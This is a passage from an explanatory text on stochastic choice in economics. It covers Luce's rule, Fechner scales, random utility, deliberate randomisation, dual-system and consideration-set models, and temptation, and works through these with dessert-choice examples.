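Luce's rule gives implausible probabilities when some options are near-copies of each other. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour, which the commuter doesn't care about. The commuter is equally likely to take either bus, and Luce's assumption requires the car and the red bus to remain equally likely. The rule therefore gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3. But the blue bus gives the commuter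 no reason to drive less often, so a more sensible prediction is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus.

The same problem arises if the numbers are shares of a population, since painting half the buses blue would not make a third of the drivers switch to the bus. The economist Gérard Debreu raised the objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony.

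One remedy is to treat the two buses as a single option, but then, as with condition alpha, someone has to decide which differences between options matter to the chooser. McFadden's nested logit model groups similar options into nests and allows for degrees of similarity. He and Natenzon show that one of its parameters can be interpreted as the distance between the options in a nest. As the distance between the two buses shrinks to zero, the car's probability rises from 1/3 back to 1/2.

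### Reading a ranking off pairs

Choice probabilities for pairs can produce a ranking even if Luce's rule fails. Count x as at least as good as y whenever P(x, y) is at least 1/2. This relation is complete, because P(x, y) and P(y, x) add up to 1 and therefore cannot both be below 1/2. It is transitive exactly when the probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity:

*If a person chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, she also chooses x over z at least half the time.*

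Finn satisfies the condition, as does everyone who follows Luce's rule, because the option with the greater weight always has the greater probability. His ranking is fruit, then cake, then yoghurt.

The condition can fail even if every choice follows a ranking. Ben ranks fruit above cake and cake above yoghurt. Suppose one colleague ranks cake first, then yoghurt, then fruit, and another ranks yoghurt first, then fruit, then cake. Two of the three would take fruit over cake, two would take cake over yoghurt, and two would take yoghurt over fruit. These majorities form a cycle, so majority votes on pairs give the group no ranking, although each member has one. A single person whose choices followed each of these three rankings with equal probability would show the same cycle in their choice probabilities.

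Even when the condition holds, the ranking might not describe choices from larger menus. Batley gives an example in which a person faces three options on five occasions. On three occasions she ranks them l, m, n, and on the other two n, l, m. From the full menu she takes l three times, n twice and m never. Yet if only m and n were available, she would choose m on three of the five occasions, so the pairwise majorities rank m above n. The Acyclicity condition of Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki rules out such cases.

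Satisfying the condition also doesn't make the ranking the person's own. Maya's choice probabilities rank cake first, but with only two desserts, they would satisfy the condition whatever their values.

### A scale of utility without lotteries

The distance of a probability from 1/2 may also carry information. If Finn takes cake over yoghurt 75% of the time, but fruit over cake only 67% of the time, perhaps cake is further above yoghurt than fruit is above cake. In 1958 Debreu worked out conditions under which such comparisons yield a cardinal utility. As Davidson and Marschak define it, the utility function has to satisfy

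P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

The idea came from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. In the nineteenth century, the German scientist Gustav Fechner built scales of sensation from how often people notice a difference. Models in which the choice probability rises with the utility difference are named after him. The utility scale in these models does not require lotteries, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

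Such a scale can exist only if the probabilities satisfy what Davidson and Marschak call the quadruple condition: if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d). The first inequality means that u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). Adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d), which means that P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d). Debreu proved that the condition is also sufficient if the probabilities vary continuously and there are enough options. There are enough if, whenever b is chosen over a with a probability of at least q and c is chosen over a with a probability of at most q, some option is chosen over a with a probability of exactly q. The scale is then unique except for its zero and unit.

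Three desserts are not enough to fix Finn's scale. If fruit has utility 1 and yoghurt has utility 0, his probabilities show only that cake lies between 1/2 and 1. The logit formula gives 0.61, but that figure depends on the formula. With more desserts, an observer could look for one that loses to fruit exactly as often as it beats yoghurt. That dessert would have a utility of 1/2. The observer could then look for further midpoints on either side of 1/2 to place cake more and more precisely.

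Real choices often don't fit such a scale, because some pairs are easier to compare than others. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Tversky and Russo, who showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which was larger. Two rectangles of equal area but different shape each got 50% of the choices. The inmates picked a third, slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. On a Fechner scale the two equal rectangles would be at the same point, so the third should have beaten both equally often.

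The same thing happens with preferences. In an example credited to Savage, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper then brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except that it has a bell. The child immediately chooses it over the first bicycle, but is still torn between it and the pony. A Fechner scale requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if x is chosen over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then P(x, z) must be at least the larger of P(x, y) and P(y, z). The child always chooses the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, and chooses the plain one over the pony half the time, so the condition requires the child to always choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony. The Caltech students also violated this condition. They chose the dominating lottery over the low-risk lottery 95% of the time, and were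 about equally likely to choose the low-risk lottery or a high-risk one, but they chose the dominating lottery over the high-risk one only 78% of the time.

He and Natenzon study a model that fits these cases. It divides the utility difference by a measure of how different the two options are:

P(x, y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)),

where F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2, and d is a distance. The better option still wins more than half the time, so an observer can read the ranking off the probabilities. But 85% in one pair and 67% in another no longer show which utility difference is greater, because the pairs may differ in how hard they are to compare.

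### Perfect and careless choosers

Fechner's method works only if people sometimes choose the option they usually reject. Someone who always takes what she ranks higher, and who ranks a above b and b above c, takes a over b with probability 1 and a over c with probability 1. Since these probabilities are equal, u(a) − u(b) must equal u(a) − u(c), so b and c must have the same utility. But she also takes b over c with probability 1, so b must have a higher utility than c. No function satisfies both requirements, so Debreu's scale doesn't exist for her.

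Davidson and Marschak use money to illustrate the problem. Someone who always takes 6¢ over 5¢ also always takes $5,000 over nothing. If equal probabilities meant equal differences, the extra cent would be worth as much to her as the $5,000. They suggest excluding probabilities of 0 and 1 from the definition, but don't work out how the theory would then have to change. If someone always chose the outcome she preferred and was never indifferent between two outcomes, the exclusion would leave no comparisons between different outcomes. She could still have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for those outcomes, since that scale doesn't use choice frequencies.

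Carelessness causes the opposite problem, making a strong preference look weak. Gita loves fruit and dislikes yoghurt, but on nine days out of ten she takes whichever is nearer without looking, and each is nearer half the time. On the tenth day she looks and takes fruit. Her probability of taking fruit is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Hari looks every day and finds the two almost equally good, but he also takes fruit 55% of the time, so Debreu's method cannot distinguish Gita's strong preference from his weak one.

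In the logit formula, probabilities depend on the product λ(u(x) − u(y)), so a probability near 50% can result from either a small utility difference or a low λ, meaning that the person pays little attention. An observer who assumed that λ was the same for everyone would conclude from Gita's 55% that she was nearly indifferent, but she might still mind if yoghurt were the only dessert left.

### When more caution means more gambling

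If the options are lotteries, the utilities in a Fechner model need not be expected utilities. Blavatskyy identified conditions under which they are, and Ryan sets these out with a small correction. They include strong stochastic transitivity, a continuity condition and common consequence independence. The last requires the probability of choosing one lottery over another to stay the same when a part they share is changed in the same way in both. In Allais's example, where only the common payment on tickets 35–100 changes between the two pairs, people must choose L2 over L1 exactly as often as L4 over L3. Someone who usually chooses L2 over L1 and L3 over L4 violates the condition.

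Applied economists often assume that it holds, and estimate risk aversion by putting expected utilities into a logit formula. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) proved that in such a model, beyond a certain point, greater risk aversion can make a person more likely to choose the riskier option.

Suppose three people choose between $40 for certain and an even chance of $10 or $90. They have different utilities for money, and each chooses by the logit formula with λ = 10.

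| Utility of m dollars | Sure amount as good as the gamble | Utility of $40 minus expected utility of the gamble | Probability of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | $50 | −10 | almost 100% |
| ln m | $30 | 0.288 | 5% |
| −1/m | $18 | 0.031 | 42% |

The third person is the most cautious and would accept as little as $18 instead of the gamble, yet gambles 42% of the time, compared with only 5% for the second person. The function −1/m is nearly flat for large amounts, so the two expected utilities differ only slightly, which with the same λ makes the probability of gambling close to 1/2.

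Multiplying the third person's utilities by 100 would reduce their probability of gambling to almost zero, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory allows this because it leaves the unit of utility arbitrary. But if every amount of money in the example were also 100 times as large, the probabilities for the second and third person would again be 5% and 42%.

This matters for anyone who infers a person's attitude to risk from how often she gambles. In the same family of utility functions, someone who values the gamble at just under $40 would also take it 42% of the time, so a researcher who observed that frequency could not tell whether she valued it at almost $40 or only $18. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend models in which a person's risk aversion varies from one occasion to the next, and she takes the option that is better given her risk aversion at the time. In such a model, a general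 shift towards caution can only reduce how often she gambles.

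## Why a rational person's choices can vary

Ben ranks fruit above cake and cake above yoghurt. One day the canteen moves the fruit behind the till, and Ben takes cake because he thinks the fruit has run out. He could have had fruit by asking, so it was still on his menu, and he chose an outcome he ranks lower. Yet he did not reason badly, and his ranking hasn't changed. If the same thing happens on 60 days in 100, he takes cake from the full menu with probability 0.60. He then prefers cake under the probability definition, although he takes fruit whenever he knows it is available.

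The two definitions agree again if Ben's menu includes only the desserts he believes he can have. His probability of taking fruit from any menu that contains it is then 1. But an observer would have to know what Ben believes before assigning any choice probability, and Samuelson's method was supposed to work without access to anyone's mind. Ben would have behaved the same way on those 60 days if he had seen the fruit and ranked cake first.

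### Ties and gaps

A person who knows exactly what her options are may still vary her choices, for instance because two options are equally good. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, work out which choice probabilities such indifference can produce. They call a stochastic choice function "induced by indifference" if there is a complete and transitive ranking such that, on every menu, the options chosen with positive probability are exactly the highest-ranked ones. At most one ranking fits, and choices from pairs determine it. If she always chooses x over y, x ranks higher, and if she sometimes chooses each, they tie.

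Such a ranking exists exactly when two conditions hold. The first is condition alpha with "sometimes" added. If she sometimes takes x from a menu, she must still sometimes take it whenever other options are removed. The second is that if she sometimes takes x when only x and y are available, and sometimes takes y from a larger menu that contains both, she must sometimes take x from the larger menu too.

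Ok and Tserenjigmid illustrate the definition with three sets of choice probabilities, which here belong to Ida, Jonas and Kira.

| Menu | Ida | Jonas | Kira |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | x 50%, y 50% | x 99%, y 1% | x 50%, y 50% |
| x, z | x 100% | x 100% | x 50%, z 50% |
| y, z | y 100% | y 100% | y 100% |
| x, y, z | x 50%, y 50% | x 99%, y 1% | x 50%, y 50% |

Ida's choices fit a ranking with x and y tied at the top and z below them, which is also the natural interpretation.

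No ranking fits Kira's choices in this way. She sometimes takes x over y and sometimes y over x, so the two would have to tie. The same is true of x and z. Then y and z would tie as well, but she always takes y over z. Her choices make sense if she cannot compare x with y or z. As in the earlier example, x could be a job at a school, z a job at a bank, and y the same bank job with a better desk.

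To cover such cases, Ok and Tserenjigmid allow comparisons to be incomplete but still transitive. A stochastic choice function is "induced by lack of strict preference" if an option has a positive probability exactly when nothing on the menu is strictly better. They count two options as tied only if both are better than the same options and worse than the same options. The school and the better bank job fail this test, because only the second is better than z. An observer who saw Kira choose only between x and z could not tell whether they were tied or incomparable, but her choices involving y show that they are incomparable.

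Jonas takes x over y 99% of the time, yet his choices also count as induced by indifference, with the same ranking as Ida's, because the definition depends only on whether a probability is above zero. It is more plausible that Jonas prefers x and occasionally takes y by mistake or in a different mood than that he is indifferent and breaks ties heavily in favour of x. The problem is worse when every option has a positive probability on every menu, because all such choices count as induced by indifference, with every option tied. Finn, who follows Luce's rule, would count as indifferent among all three desserts, although he takes fruit six times as often as yoghurt. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat their definition as a necessary but not sufficient condition for variation that comes only from indifference.

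### Trying things out

Someone with a clear favourite may take other options now and then to see what they are like. Ok and Tserenjigmid call choice probabilities "compatible with experimentation" if there is a complete and transitive ranking that meets three conditions:

- Whatever she takes most often from a menu is among the best options on it.
- If she ranks x above y, she never takes y more often than x from a menu that contains both.
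- If she takes x more often than y from every menu that contains both and from which she ever takes y, she ranks x above y.

Jonas's choices meet these conditions with the ranking x ≻ y ≻ z, and the last condition rules out a tie between x and y. His 99% therefore fits a tie under one definition and a strict preference under the other. We would need further evidence about Jonas, such as what he says about the two options, to tell which explanation is right.

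Experimentation can explain some patterns of choice that ties or gaps in a person's preferences cannot. Suppose Lena ranks x above y and y above z, and takes the best option on each menu 90% of the time and the second best 10% of the time. She sometimes takes z when offered only x and z or only y and z, but never when offered all three. If her choices varied only because she lacked a strict preference, neither x nor y would be strictly better than z for her, so she would sometimes take z from the full menu too.

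Choice frequencies can also fit indifference but not experimentation. Suppose someone takes x over y half the time, x over z half the time and y over z 60% of the time, and takes x, y and z from the full menu 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. Indifference among all three fits, because every probability is positive. Under experimentation, the even splits would require x to tie with both y and z, so y would also tie with z, but she takes y more often than z whenever both are available.

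Under this definition, experimentation cannot explain why Maya would take cake on 56% of days if she ranks fruit above it, because the dessert she takes most often would have to be one of the best. But the definition covers only occasional trials. A newcomer to the canteen may like fruit best so far and still spend most of her first month trying other desserts in case one is better. During that month, she is, with good reason, more likely to choose a dessert she currently ranks below fruit than to choose fruit.

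### Changing tastes

Lena's ranking never changes, but in a random utility model a person's ranking varies. Because only the order of the utilities affects a choice, the model can be defined as a probability distribution over strict rankings. On each occasion, the person's ranking is drawn from this distribution, and the person chooses the highest-ranked option on the menu. The choice probability P(x | M) is the total probability of the rankings in which x is the best option on M.

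Whether a person's tastes have changed or only their circumstances depends on how detailed the descriptions of the outcomes are. Thoma gives the example of a coffee drinker who has tea before important meetings. This person's ranking of "coffee" and "tea" changes when there is an important meeting, but a single ranking fits all their choices if the description of each outcome includes whether such a meeting follows.

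Every random utility model satisfies a condition called regularity:

*Adding an option to a menu never raises the choice probability of an option already there.*

To see why, take a menu M that includes x and a larger menu N that contains all of M. Any ranking that puts x first on N also puts x first on M, which is condition alpha applied to each ranking separately. The rankings that lead her to take x from N are therefore among those that lead her to take x from M, so P(x | N) cannot be greater than P(x | M). In the two camera questions, adding camera C raised B's share. This violates regularity, so no probability distribution over rankings of the three cameras can produce those answers.

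With three options, regularity is also sufficient, and the choice probabilities determine the distribution. The ranking x ≻ y ≻ z has probability

P(y | {y, z}) − P(y | {x, y, z}).

The first term is the probability that y ranks above z, and the second is the probability that y ranks first. If y ranks above z but not first, x must be first, so the difference is the probability of the ranking x ≻ y ≻ z. Regularity ensures that this difference is not negative. Finn takes cake over yoghurt 75% of the time and takes cake from the full menu 30% of the time, so the ranking fruit ≻ cake ≻ yoghurt has a probability of 45%. The probabilities of the other five rankings follow in the same way.

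| Ranking, best first | Probability for Finn |
|---|---|
| fruit, cake, yoghurt | 45% |
| fruit, yoghurt, cake | 15% |
| cake, fruit, yoghurt | 26% |
| cake, yoghurt, fruit | 4% |
| yoghurt, fruit, cake | 7% |
| yoghurt, cake, fruit | 3% |

Finn's tastes may therefore change between six rankings. But he could also make the same choices if he were experimenting while always ranking fruit above cake and cake above yoghurt, or if he were indifferent among all three. Even someone who knew his choice probabilities exactly wouldn't know whether he has one ranking or six.

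With four or more options, regularity is not enough. McFadden and the economist Marcel Richter found a condition that is necessary and sufficient, and Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, proves it in a single paragraph. The condition applies to every list of events in which each event is the choice of one of certain options from a certain menu. The same event may appear more than once. The probabilities of the listed events must never add up to more than the largest number of them that can occur under a single ranking.

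The condition is necessary because the sum of the probabilities is a weighted average of the number of events that occur under each ranking, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. To show that the condition is also sufficient, Stoye treats each ranking as a point whose coordinates are its choice probabilities, all 0 or 1. Mixtures of rankings fill a flat-faced solid whose corners are these points. Any choice probabilities outside the solid lie beyond one of its faces, and that face corresponds to a list of events for which they violate the condition.

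A person who follows a single ranking can make at most two of the choices "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x". If her ranking varies from day to day, the probabilities of the three choices therefore add up to at most 2. The sum is exactly 2 if she follows each of the rankings that gave Ben and two colleagues a circular majority (x ≻ y ≻ z, y ≻ z ≻ x and z ≻ x ≻ y) on a third of days, because each choice then has probability 2/3.

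When all three options are available, she takes each a third of the time. Each of her choices follows a transitive ranking, so a circle of probabilities doesn't prove that preferences are circular. But a strong enough circle is evidence against changing tastes. If all three probabilities were 70%, they would add up to 2.1, and no mixture of rankings can produce a total above 2.

Stoye notes that checking such triangles is enough for choices from pairs among up to five options. For larger problems, computing all the inequalities is usually impractical.

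### Different rankings behind the same frequencies

With four or more options, even exact choice probabilities may not determine the distribution of rankings. For example, two people might each switch between two rankings of four desserts, x, y, z and w, with equal probability.

| | Half the time | Half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Paula | x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ w | y ≻ x ≻ w ≻ z |
| Quinn | x ≻ y ≻ w ≻ z | y ≻ x ≻ z ≻ w |

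If both x and y are on the menu, Paula and Quinn each take x half the time and y half the time. If only one of the two is available, they always take it. If the menu contains only z and w, they take each half the time. Their choice probabilities are the same on every menu, but they have no ranking in common. Paula ranks z above w on the days when she ranks x above y, while Quinn ranks z above w on the days when y ranks above x. Their choice probabilities don't reveal this difference, because a single choice shows only which available option ranks highest. An observer could discover it by asking for two choices on the same day, one between x and y and one between z and w.

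Lin (2026) surveys ways around the problem in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*. One is to collect richer data, as Dutta and colleagues (2026) did with records they call random binary choice paths. Turansick (2022) found the exact conditions under which only one distribution of rankings could produce a given set of ordinary choice probabilities. Suleymanov (2024) showed that whenever at least one distribution fits the probabilities, exactly one of those that fit has a property called branching independence. Researchers can report that distribution as a standard, but a person's actual rankings may not follow it.

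Another solution is to use lotteries and restrict which rankings are allowed. In 2006 Gul and Pesendorfer proved that the distribution is unique if every ranking follows expected utility. Suppose someone's utility is always 1 for fruit and 0 for no dessert, but her utility for cake varies daily. She chooses between cake and a sealed box that contains fruit with probability t and is otherwise empty. She takes the cake on days when her utility for it is above t. If she takes it on 80% of days when t is 0.6 and on 30% when t is 0.7, her utility for cake lies between those values on about half of all days. By varying t, an observer can recover the whole distribution.

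With more prizes, several utilities can vary together. How often she chooses one lottery over another then depends on a weighted sum of her utilities, and the observer can change the weights by changing the lotteries. The distributions of all these sums determine the joint distribution of the utilities, including links like the one between Paula's two comparisons.

Expected utility rules out the choices people commonly make in Allais's example, so Lin asks whether the result holds for theories that allow them. It holds for disappointment aversion, which adds one number to expected utility to describe how a person weighs outcomes better or worse than the lottery as a whole. It fails for a broader class called betweenness preferences, in which a mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as each of them. For weighted expected utility, which belongs to that class, the distribution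 is unique with three prizes but not always with four or more. Lin concludes that being close to expected utility does not guarantee a unique answer, and leaves open what would.

### Randomising on purpose

A person's choices may also vary because she wants to leave them to chance. In 1985 the American economist Mark Machina pointed out that someone might rank a random mixture of two options above either option alone. This is impossible under expected utility, because a mixture's value is an average of its parts' values, but other ways of ranking lotteries allow it.

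Suppose Omar judges a lottery by calculating its expected utility under two utility functions and multiplying the results. The bold function assigns utilities of 1, 2 and 5 to $0, $50 and $100, and the cautious function assigns them 1, 6 and 7.

| Lottery | Bold | Cautious | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 for certain | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Even chance of $100 or nothing | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Coin toss to decide between the two | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
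| 71% chance of $50, 14% of $100, 15% of nothing | 2.27 | 5.39 | 12.24 |

Offered the sure $50 and the even gamble, Omar does best by choosing each with probability 1/2. He ranks this mixture above either option alone, so he isn't just breaking a tie. In *Deliberately Stochastic* (2019), Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues develop a general model of such people. Each person has a fixed ranking of lotteries and chooses each available option with the probability that produces the highest-ranked mixture.

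The model can be tested without knowing the person's ranking. Suppose she chooses a mixture from one menu that she could also have obtained from a second. If she always chooses the best mixture available, her choice from the second menu must be at least as good as anything obtainable from the first. So nothing obtainable from the first menu may give a better chance than that choice of reaching some amounts of money and no worse a chance of reaching any. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a person's choices fit the model exactly when they satisfy this condition, extended to chains of any number of menus.

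Deliberate randomisation leads to violations of regularity, as the last lottery in the table illustrates. If Omar can choose only between that lottery and the sure $50, he always takes the lottery, because any chance of the sure $50 would lower the product. If the even gamble is added, his best mixture is half sure $50 and half even gamble. Adding the gamble raises the probability of the sure $50 from 0 to 1/2, because Omar wants the sure $50 only in combination with the gamble. No distribution over fixed rankings of the three options can produce this increase. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that regularity must fail somewhere whenever a person in their model randomises for any reason except indifference.

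Whether Omar is rational is less clear than in the other cases. Suppose he tosses the coin and it assigns him the sure $50. He values this at 12 and another toss at 12.5, so he will want to toss again if he may, and the same is true after every toss. He can stop if he counts the risk he has already taken as part of what he chose, but then he cannot judge his options only by what may still happen. Someone who thinks it irrational to want endless tosses can reject his ranking, but not for being incomplete or intransitive.

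A wish to randomise need not violate regularity. In Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, a person chooses the probabilities that maximise

Σ [u(x) p(x) − c(p(x))],

where p(x) is the probability of taking x and c is a function that can make it worthwhile to spread the probabilities out. If c(p) = p ln p, the result is the logit formula. With Finn's utilities of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, always taking fruit would give a total of 1.79. His actual probabilities give an expected utility of only 1.40, but the other term adds 0.90, for a total of 2.30, and no other probabilities do better.

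Fudenberg and colleagues interpret this term in two ways. Finn may be unsure how much he will enjoy each dessert and spread his choices to guard against being wrong. Or it may take effort to carry out a choice exactly, so he accepts some risk of taking the wrong dessert. His choice probabilities are the same under both interpretations, although he wants the variation only under the first.

Evidence other than the choice probabilities can help separate these explanations. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with repeated questions, most participants said afterwards that they had changed their answers deliberately. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also cite a study of German university admissions by Dwenger and colleagues. Applicants submit several rankings of universities at the same time, and a random draw determines which one counts. A significant fraction submitted contradictory rankings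 even when they had no strategic reason to, and a survey of applicants suggested that they did so on purpose.

In an experiment by Kircher and co-authors, participants could keep €7.50 and leave another person nothing, give each of them €5, or choose a lottery between these two outcomes. About a third chose the lottery. They could choose to randomise in a single decision, so the researchers did not have to infer that wish from variation in participants' answers.

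## Errors that make the preferred option the less chosen one

Maya may rank fruit above cake every day and still take cake on 56 days in 100, by mistake rather than out of indifference, curiosity or a wish to leave her dessert to chance. Mistakes can have this effect only if they are biased towards cake.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose Maya prefers fruit to cake, but slightly misjudges the desserts when she reaches the counter and takes whichever seems better at that moment. She takes cake only if her error favours it by more than the real gap between the two. If errors of each size favour cake and fruit equally often, then at most half of her errors favour cake, and some of those are too small to change her choice. She therefore takes fruit more than half the time.

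The same is true if Maya is merely careless, like Gita, who usually grabs whichever dessert is nearer but still takes her favourite 55% of the time. Economists use the term "trembling hand" for carelessness that favours no option. Such carelessness can bring Maya's probability of taking fruit very close to 1/2, but never down to 0.44.

This guarantee holds only for pairs. Suppose the canteen adds yoghurt, which Maya ranks about level with cake. She always judges fruit correctly but makes large errors about cake and yoghurt. These errors are independent of each other and as often too high as too low, and they make each of the two seem better than fruit on 45% of days. If she is offered fruit and only one of the others, she takes fruit 55% of the time. When all three are available, she takes fruit only if neither of the others seems better, which happens on about 30% of days (0.55 × 0.55).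 She takes cake and yoghurt on about 35% each. Fruit is now the dessert she takes least often, although she has no bias against it.

Systematic error can make a person choose the less preferred option more often, even when there are only two options. Suppose Maya prefers fruit to cake, but the canteen displays the cake at eye level beside the till. If this makes the cake look better to her than the fruit on most days, she will take cake on most days.

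### Deliberate and automatic choices

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, build a model of choice on this division. With probability α, a person deliberates and takes the option on the menu that ranks highest in a strict ranking. Otherwise she chooses automatically by Luce's rule, with weights that may reflect how conspicuous or familiar each option is rather than how good it is. The probability that she takes x from the menu M is therefore

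P(x | M) = (1 − α) w(x) / Σ w(y) + α if x is the best option on M, and

P(x | M) = (1 − α) w(x) / Σ w(y) if it is not,

where the sum runs over all the options y on the menu.

Suppose Maya deliberates on 30% of days, when she always takes fruit, and otherwise chooses automatically, with weights of 0.2 for fruit and 0.8 for cake. She takes fruit with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. If the weights were equal, her automatic choices would contain only random error and the model would reduce to the trembling hand. The unequal weights add the systematic error that puts cake ahead. Cake can lead only if she deliberates less than half the time, because otherwise her deliberate choices alone give fruit at least 50%. When she deliberates on 30% of days, cake leads only if she takes fruit in less than 29% of her automatic choices.

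Her choices between fruit and cake do not reveal her ranking, her α or her weights. An α of 0.2 with weights of 0.3 for fruit and 0.7 for cake would also give fruit 44%. Someone who ranks cake first, deliberates 12% of the time and has equal weights would choose fruit just as often, since she takes cake with probability 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.56. Masatlioglu and Vu distinguish such people by looking at what happens when a third option is added to the menu.

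Their own example has four options, x, y, z and t, offered only two or three at a time. Suppose these are the choices of Rosa, another customer.

| Menu | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | 40% | 60% | – |
| x, z | 40% | – | 60% |
| y, z | – | 60% | 40% |
| x, y, z | 31% | 34% | 34% |

Rosa also takes t over x 60% of the time, and takes each of y and z over t 60% of the time. On every menu that includes x, she takes it less often than anything else. If she follows the dual-system model, x is still her best option, so a canteen that went by these frequencies to drop her least favourite dessert would drop the one she likes most.

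The evidence for this is in the odds, meaning the probability of one option divided by that of another.

| | Odds in the pair | Odds with x, y and z available |
|---|---|---|
| x against y | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| x against z | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| y against z | 1.50 | 1.00 |

Under Luce's rule on its own, none of these odds would change. In the dual-system model, the odds of the best option x against any other option y are

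w(x) / w(y) + [α / (1 − α)] × W / w(y),

where W is the total weight of the menu. Adding an option makes W larger, so the odds of the best option always rise. Here only x gains against both of the others, so x ranks first. To order y and z, compare their odds with and without x. When x is absent, Rosa takes the better of the two whenever she deliberates. When x is present, she takes x on those occasions, and the odds between y and z depend only on their automatic weights. The odds of y fall from 1.50 to 1.00 when x arrives, so y must be the better of the two. The same comparison places t last.

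Since Rosa takes y and z equally often when x is available, they have equal weights. She takes y over z 60% of the time, so α + (1 − α) × 0.5 = 0.6, which gives α = 0.2. She takes x over y 40% of the time, which equals 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, so x has a quarter of the weight in that pair and y has three times the weight of x. An observer can now predict her choices from all four options without having seen her face that menu. She will take x, her best option, 28% of the time and each of the others 24% of the time, even though x is the option she takes least often from every smaller menu.

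Masatlioglu and Vu use the example to warn against inferring welfare directly from choice frequencies. The warning is sound, but their alternative assumes that Rosa deliberates equally often on every menu. People may well deliberate less when a menu is long or its options are hard to tell apart. Suppose someone chooses x over y, y over z and z over x 75% of the time each, and chooses each option a third of the time when all three are available. If α can change with the menu, these choices fit x ≻ y ≻ z, y ≻ z ≻ x and z ≻ x ≻ y, so an observer can't tell from them which option is best.

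In the model, if the automatic weights follow the same order as the ranking, the person chooses the best option on any menu most often, even if α varies. If the weights run the other way, the choice frequencies may not form an order. Suppose α is 1/4, the ranking is x ≻ y ≻ z, and the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 respectively. The person then chooses x over y 50% of the time and y over z 55% of the time, but x over z only 44% of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, even though the ranking never changes and either system alone would satisfy the condition.

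Masatlioglu and Vu also fitted the model to an experiment by Roelofsma and Read, in which 88 people chose between payments of 7 guilders in one week, 8 in two weeks, 9 in four weeks and 10 in seven weeks. Assuming that people ranked earlier payments higher, they estimated α at 0.625. The model fitted the shares choosing each payment far better than logit did, with an adjusted R² of 0.95 against 0.45. But it used four free parameters to fit only six shares, and each share combined the single answers of 88 people, who may have had different rankings rather than a common ranking and a habit of automatic choice. The estimate also does not show a reversal, because an α above 1/2 always leaves the best option ahead.

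Other people sometimes influence the automatic weights. Many online shops list their own products alongside other sellers' and decide which appear first. Masatlioglu and Vu apply the model to such shops, assuming that customers' automatic choices favour products near the top. If the order of the list doesn't affect what customers choose when they deliberate, the shop does best to list products by how much it earns from each. A record of what customers buy then partly reflects the shop's profits rather than the customers' rankings.

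### Options that go unnoticed

A person can also take the worse option too often without ever choosing badly from what she sees. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, describe someone who notices each option with a certain probability and takes the best option she notices. Write a(x) for the probability that she notices x. If she notices each option independently of the others, she takes x with probability

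P(x | M) = a(x) × ∏ (1 − a(y)),

where the product runs over every option y on the menu that she ranks above x. In other words, she has to notice x and miss everything better.

Suppose Sam ranks fruit above cake, but the fruit sits in a plain bowl that he notices on only 30% of days. He notices the cake on 90% of days. He takes fruit whenever he notices it, and he takes cake when he notices only the cake, which happens on 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of days. On the remaining 7% of days, he notices neither and leaves without dessert. He therefore takes cake more than twice as often as fruit, even though he prefers fruit.

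His ranking can still be recovered by removing one dessert at a time. Without fruit on the counter, his probability of taking cake rises from 63% to 90%. Without cake, his probability of taking fruit stays at 30%. He takes cake less often when fruit is available, but cake has no effect on how often he takes fruit, so he must rank fruit higher. Manzini and Mariotti proved that such choice probabilities determine both the ranking and the probability of noticing each option.

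This works only if the observer knows how often Sam leaves with nothing. If the canteen records only sales, the observer sees that fruit makes up 32% of Sam's purchases and cake 68%. Removing either dessert raises the other's share to 100%, so the difference that revealed his ranking disappears.

Adding a bad option can help an observer distinguish inattention from automatic choice. If the canteen introduces yoghurt and Sam ranks it last, he still takes fruit 30% of the time and cake 63%. In the dual-system model, however, adding any option lowers the probability of every other option, because it has some chance of attracting an automatic choice. The remedies also differ. Telling Sam where the fruit is would solve his problem completely, but Maya may know where it is and still reach for the cake.

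### Temptation

Maya might know she does this and pay the canteen a small fee to keep the cake out of her sight. For someone who always takes the best option available, this would waste money, because removing an option cannot improve the best one left. The fee makes sense only if having the cake available is bad for her, either because she would take it or because she would have to resist it.

Gul and Pesendorfer proposed a model of such choices in 2001. Each option x has a long-run utility u(x) and a temptation utility v(x). A person choosing from a menu takes the option with the highest total u(x) + v(x). Beforehand, she values the menu M at

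U(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where each maximum is over all the options on the menu. This equals the long-run utility of what she will take, minus the cost of resisting the most tempting option if she takes something else.

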